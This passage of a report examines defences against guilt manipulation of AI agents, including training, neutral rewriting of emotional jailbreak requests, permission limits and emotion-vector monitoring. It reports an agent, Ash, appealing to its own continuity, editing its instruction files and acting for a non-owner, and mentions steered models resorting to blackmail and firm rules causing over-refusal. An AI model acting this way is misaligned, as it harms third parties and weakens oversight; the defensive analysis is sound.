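If a model doesn't mention a persuasion tactic, that is only weak evidence that it suspects nothing. In Jordan's main experiment, none of the 5,400 replies after a concession mentioned one. But Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that models almost never mentioned a replaced message when only told to continue, even when they could often identify it if asked. Asking the model in a copy of the finished conversation whether it suspected anything would help here too, although the question itself may prompt it to say that it suspected a test.

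## Defences and what they cost

A developer can defend against guilt manipulation through training, the way the agent handles a conversation, the software around it, and monitoring while it runs. The most important test of a defence is whether it still works after a customer has persuaded the agent. Rules that the model applies itself may then fail. Limits that other software enforces still work, but they only restrict what the agent can do, not what it can write.

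| Defence | Where it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to admit mistakes and resist pressure | Training | Partly tested |
| Rewriting a message in neutral language | Conversation | Tested on single messages |
| Keeping repair proportionate and within existing permissions | Conversation | Proposed |
| Supplying words for a refusal | Conversation | Tested on people only |
| Fixed permissions, owner confirmation and verified identity | System | Partly tested: familiar from software security, but not measured against blame |
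| A way to end an exchange, and a complaints route to a person | System | Proposed |
| Watching emotion vectors for warning signs | Monitoring | Proposed |

### Training a model to own its mistakes

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model to have, asks Claude to own its mistakes as an ethically mature adult would, but says this does not require "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Anthropic argues, partly on practical grounds, that fear distorts judgement, so people who are anxious about failing often behave worse than people who feel secure. Claude should also be able to recognise a mistake without concluding that its commitment to safety and ethics is "flimsy or unreal". It "doesn't need to take the bait" when users apply persistent pressure or psychological tactics to make it act against its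 values.

An agent with this attitude could admit that it gave the wrong delivery date without treating that mistake as a reason to reveal another customer's address. But these passages describe only an attitude and don't specify how much an agent owes someone it has wronged.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more procedural. It puts the assistant's own messages at the bottom of its chain of command, with no authority. The model must not let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules. The same applies to moral arguments, such as a claim that thousands of people will die if the model refuses. In the parcel story, the shop is the developer and outranks the customer, who gains no authority over addresses even if the agent has written that it will do whatever it takes.

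This rule addresses the possibility that a model complies to stay consistent with its apology. It can't entirely remove the apology's influence, because the apology stays in the conversation.

OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt self-preservation as a goal. Ash, the agent that a researcher blamed for a privacy breach, appealed to its own continuity as a reason to keep its memory file. That was the wrong reason by OpenAI's standard, but Ash ran on another company's model, so this was not a failure of OpenAI's training.

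These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects are relevant to guilt manipulation, since a customer may blame the agent for a promise it never made, and Ash promised to leave a server it had no way to leave.

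Both documents describe goals that the models do not always meet. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution’s ideals". OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measures how well models follow its document. The tests cover the whole document, so a good overall score would not show how a model responds to blame.

There is some evidence that this kind of training works. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Although these texts resembled ordinary documents rather than demonstrations of how to answer a user, they improved the models' alignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This gives some support to a suggestion from Anthropic's research on emotions that developers include more examples of resilience and "composed empathy"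 in the text a model first learns from. However, better alignment does not show that the models handle repair requests better.

Agents may also need their own training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. The company later added tools to these environments.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues on flattery comes closest to training resistance to emotional pressure. Models that had learned less flattery refused more of the harmful requests with emotional endings. But the researchers had trained the comparison models to flatter, so the result shows that developers can avoid some of the damage from such training, not that they can make an ordinary released model more resistant.

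### Rewriting the message before the model sees it

Panda and Rai, who rewrote harmful requests in 11 emotional tones, also tested a defence in which a second model, GPT-4.1, restated each message in neutral language, keeping its meaning. The model under test received only the neutral version. The table shows average compliance rates across the 16 models.

| Test set | Original request | Natural emotional versions | After neutral rewriting |
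|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On the first two test sets, rewriting lowered compliance almost to the level of the original requests, which is consistent with it removing the emotion and little else. The size of the drop is less certain because the emotional versions apparently had 11 chances to succeed with each request. If the neutral versions had fewer, that explains some of the drop.

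On JailbreakHub, a test set of jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice, compliance was far lower after rewriting than for the original requests. Rewriting may also have removed the tricks already in these prompts. That is welcome in a defence, but it means the result provides little evidence about emotion in particular.

Rewriting did not protect every model equally. Grok 4's compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 28.5% to 5.5%, while the smallest Qwen model's fell from 74% to 33%.

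Panda and Rai tested only single messages, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the rewriting. Both limits matter for guilt framing. A neutral version of the customer's complaint would still state that the agent gave the wrong date, and the agent's apology would still be in the conversation. Scolding was among the least successful tones, so removing it may remove the least dangerous part of the message.

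Rewriting a message in neutral terms also removes information. A frightened or despairing message may call for a different kind of help, which a model can't offer if it receives only the neutral version. A developer could give the neutral version to the part of the system that decides whether to grant a request and the original to the part that writes the reply. The developer would need to test either arrangement on honest complaints before using it, because tests on harmful requests don't measure how often rewriting distorts legitimate ones.

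### Keeping repair in proportion

Another approach limits what the agent may offer to make up for a mistake and leaves the message unchanged. The agent should offer no more than the harm warrants and use only the powers it had before the mistake. OpenAI has similar requirements for agents in general, asking that their actions be proportionate, easy to reverse where possible, and minimally disruptive to users and non-users. The proposal to apply these principles to apologies still needs testing.

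For example, a university library's booking agent mistakenly cancels a student's study room the afternoon before an exam. The agent can book free rooms and waive small fines. It can't change other people's bookings or exceed a student's weekly limit on hours. The student is upset and makes five requests.

| Request | Is it proportionate? | Does the agent have permission? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
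| An admission that the agent cancelled the room | Yes | Yes | Admit it and apologise |
| A free room of the same size that afternoon | Yes | Yes | Book it |
| Two extra hours the next morning, above the weekly limit | Yes | No | Ask a librarian |
| All of this year's library fines waived | No | Yes, because each fine is small | Decline |
| A room that another group has booked | No | No | Decline |

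The third and fourth requests show why the rule needs both parts. The extra hours are reasonable compensation, but a librarian has to approve them. The agent can waive the fines, but they have nothing to do with the cancelled room.

The rule also sets a stopping point. If the student rejects the new room because it has no window, the original harm has not grown, so the agent owes nothing more. Ash, by contrast, looked for something bigger to offer when Alex rejected its first repair.

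The rule's weakness is that the model has to apply it, and pressure may distort the model's judgement of what is proportionate. Permission is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on how badly the student was treated.

An agent might also find it easier to refuse with a ready-made sentence that admits the fault and declines the request. Research on people gives this idea modest support. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked participants to unlock and hand over their phones. The experimenter told some that they could refuse and gave others words to use, such as "I'd rather not".

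Across two experiments with 497 people, those who received the words felt about a quarter of a standard deviation freer to refuse. Fewer of them handed over their phones (70% compared with 80% in the first experiment, and 78% compared with 83% in the second), but the difference was not statistically significant even when Schlund and colleagues combined the experiments. The effect on people's feelings was clearer, but it is also the effect least likely to carry over to a model.

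### Limits that don't depend on the model

The shop could set up its database so that the agent can retrieve only the logged-in customer's records. If a customer then persuaded the agent to look up somebody else's address, the database would return nothing. The program that checks the account never reads the conversation, so neither the accusation nor the apology can affect it.

This works only if the agent can't change the limits. Ash could edit the files that held its instructions, so the rules in those files were little more than advice. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the narrowest access its task requires, which software engineers call least privilege. It also recommends keeping a structured record of which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when its authority expires, so that the surrounding platform can enforce these limits. Only the original user or developer can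 widen them. The agent must stay within them even when going further seems to be in the user's interest, because a repair request always presents the forbidden act as a kindness.

Limits can also reduce the harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, a cap on refunds restricts the amount a persistent customer can extract, however much the agent apologises.

The system can require the owner's confirmation for acts that are hard to undo. Ash did ask for confirmation before it reset its email account to protect a secret, but it asked Natalie, the non-owner who wanted the secret deleted. The confirmation request should go to the owner through a channel that the person making the demand can't use. It should also describe the specific act, such as "send customer B's address to customer A", because an owner who sees only "resolve a complaint about a late parcel" might approve it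 without realising that it involves sharing an address.

OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial matters could lead people to approve everything automatically. An agent can avoid many of these requests by choosing reversible actions, such as archiving an email instead of deleting it, or by making a backup first.

Verified identity determines whose instructions the agent follows and whose records it may open. When an impersonator approached Ash, checking a permanent user number exposed the deception, but trusting a display name did not. Under strict checks, however, an owner who loses access to the approved account may be unable to regain control. Identity checks alone also don't help in the late parcel case, because the angry customer really is who they claim to be. They help there only when combined with permissions that stop one customer from seeing another's records.

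Ash also needed a tool for closing or muting the conversation, which would have prevented the pressure from building. But the same tool could shut out someone with a genuine grievance, so closing a conversation should send the complaint and the full log to a person.

A staff member who handles complaints could check whether the agent promised delivery by Friday and approve compensation that the agent can't. A complaints route also weakens the argument that only immediate compliance can undo the harm of a refusal. Social engineers can manipulate staff too, so the shop should also limit what staff can disclose.

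These controls offer little protection against harmful text. A model that has learned how to make a dangerous substance can write out the instructions without access to a database or special permission. Developers can add a filter that reads only the model's reply, not the user's accusation. But if the filter is a language model, an apology in the reply may bias it, as apologies biased most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. Removing apologies before the filter reads the reply might reduce this bias.

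Permissions also can't protect information already in the conversation. If the agent has looked up an address to answer a courier's question, it can repeat the address to the next person who writes in the same channel. To prevent this, the shop would have to keep each person's conversation separate.

### Emotion vectors as a warning

Anthropic suggests measuring emotion vectors during a model's training or use. A sudden rise in activity linked to desperation or panic could trigger closer scrutiny of what the model does next. The developer would not have to list every kind of misbehaviour in advance, because the same emotion can precede many kinds.

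This generality is also a problem for guilt. The "guilty" vector might be just as active when an agent rightly apologises for a wrong date as when it is about to disclose an address. The agent might also disclose the address with little activity in that vector, since a model can write contrite words without a strong internal representation of guilt.

In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 complaints a month, of which 100 are attempts at manipulation. An alarm detects 90 of these but also goes off in 5% of the 9,900 honest complaints, or 495. About 85% of the alarms would therefore concern honest customers. Ending the conversation at every alarm would mostly cut off these customers, but few of them would notice if an alarm only delayed actions involving another customer's records.

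Only a company with access to the model's internal activity can use such an alarm, so most shops that rent a model from a developer can't. The idea is also at an early stage, and Anthropic presents monitoring only as a potential application of its findings.

A developer could also change the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make its model less likely to write code that cheats, and its steering experiments support this. The experiments did not test repair requests. Weakening the "nervous" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail, so suppressing negative emotions in general might make a model harder to manipulate but also remove a restraint on harmful behaviour.

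### What honest users lose

A model that learns to treat every accusation as an attack will deny real mistakes. When someone has a fair complaint, as Alex had at first, it will neither apologise nor fix the problem.

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users mean well, which is hard to reconcile with any defence that requires the agent to detect insincere complaints. Fixed permissions avoid this conflict by letting the agent believe everything the customer says about the parcel, since its answer about the address doesn't depend on whether the story is true. This is a good reason to rely on permissions first and to use manipulation detection only as an addition.

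Firm rules can also produce too many refusals. OpenAI says that a model should generally refuse to argue about how higher-ranking rules apply to what it is doing. This makes it harder for a manipulator to talk the model out of a refusal, but also for a user whom the model has refused by mistake, such as one who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A complaints route lets such users appeal to someone else, but it is slower, and each permission that a developer withholds from the agent adds reasonable requests to the queue.

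Training a model to apologise less has a different drawback. Anthropic warns that training models to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations intact and teach the models to hide them, which it calls "a form of learned deception". Developers and researchers would then learn less from what the model writes. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic therefore says it wants Claude to avoid masking any internal states it may have, but also to follow professional norms, which may mean keeping minor reactions to itself.

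A developer could reduce this risk by training the model to state exactly what it did wrong and what it can do about it, and to avoid promising unlimited amends. This training wouldn't need to change how the model expresses regret. It would have helped Ash, which lost credibility by making imprecise claims about what it had deleted.

### The case for giving agents guilt

Some researchers see guilt as a trait worth building into artificial agents. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) studies simple simulated agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and tend to copy whichever strategies score well. In the simulation, guilt lowers an agent's score after it defects and can lead it to cooperate from then on.

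Some agents feel guilty whatever their partner does. Others, called socially guilty, feel guilty only if their partner does too, and finding out further reduces their payoff. Unfeeling defectors never feel guilty and never cooperate.

In one version of the game, each player gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The table shows the total scores after ten rounds if guilt takes away 1 point, not counting the points lost by checking a partner's guilt.

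| Pair of agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two unfeeling defectors | 0 | 0 |
| Two guilty agents | 8 | 8 |
| A guilty agent and an unfeeling defector | −10 | 18 |
| A socially guilty agent and an unfeeling defector | 0 | 0 |

Two guilty agents both defect in the first round, take a penalty for it, and then cooperate nine times. A guilty agent paired with a defector that feels no guilt also starts cooperating, and the defector exploits it in every remaining round.

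When every agent could meet every other, unconditional guilt did not survive this exploitation. Social guilt could spread if checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, and it did best when feeling guilty reduced the payoff about as much as cooperating did. Guilt did better when agents interacted only with their neighbours, because guilty agents formed clusters that partly protected them. In networks where a few agents had many connections, even unconditional guilt became common if cooperation brought large enough benefits. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that designers might include guilt in future artificial agents to bring their behaviour closer to what people expect.

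In the simulation, agents that make amends for their wrongs can do much better together than agents that never do, which is a reason to preserve this tendency in a model. But agents that feel guilt unconditionally do badly against partners that feel none. A public assistant is at greater risk of meeting such partners, because anyone can message it and it has no cluster of guilt-prone neighbours to protect it.

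Social guilt would be a poor solution for such an assistant. A customer whose parcel arrived late has no reason to show guilt, having done nothing wrong, so an assistant that made amends only to customers who showed guilt would fail the people most entitled to them. A manipulative customer could also fake remorse without giving anything up, whereas agents in the simulation can always find out whether their partner feels guilty.

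The game also has no counterpart to the person most at risk in the parcel story, the other customer whose address the shop's agent would give out to make amends. Guilty agents in the simulation lose their own points. A closer simulation would let them compensate their partners with a third player's points, and would test whether guilt still left the whole group better off.
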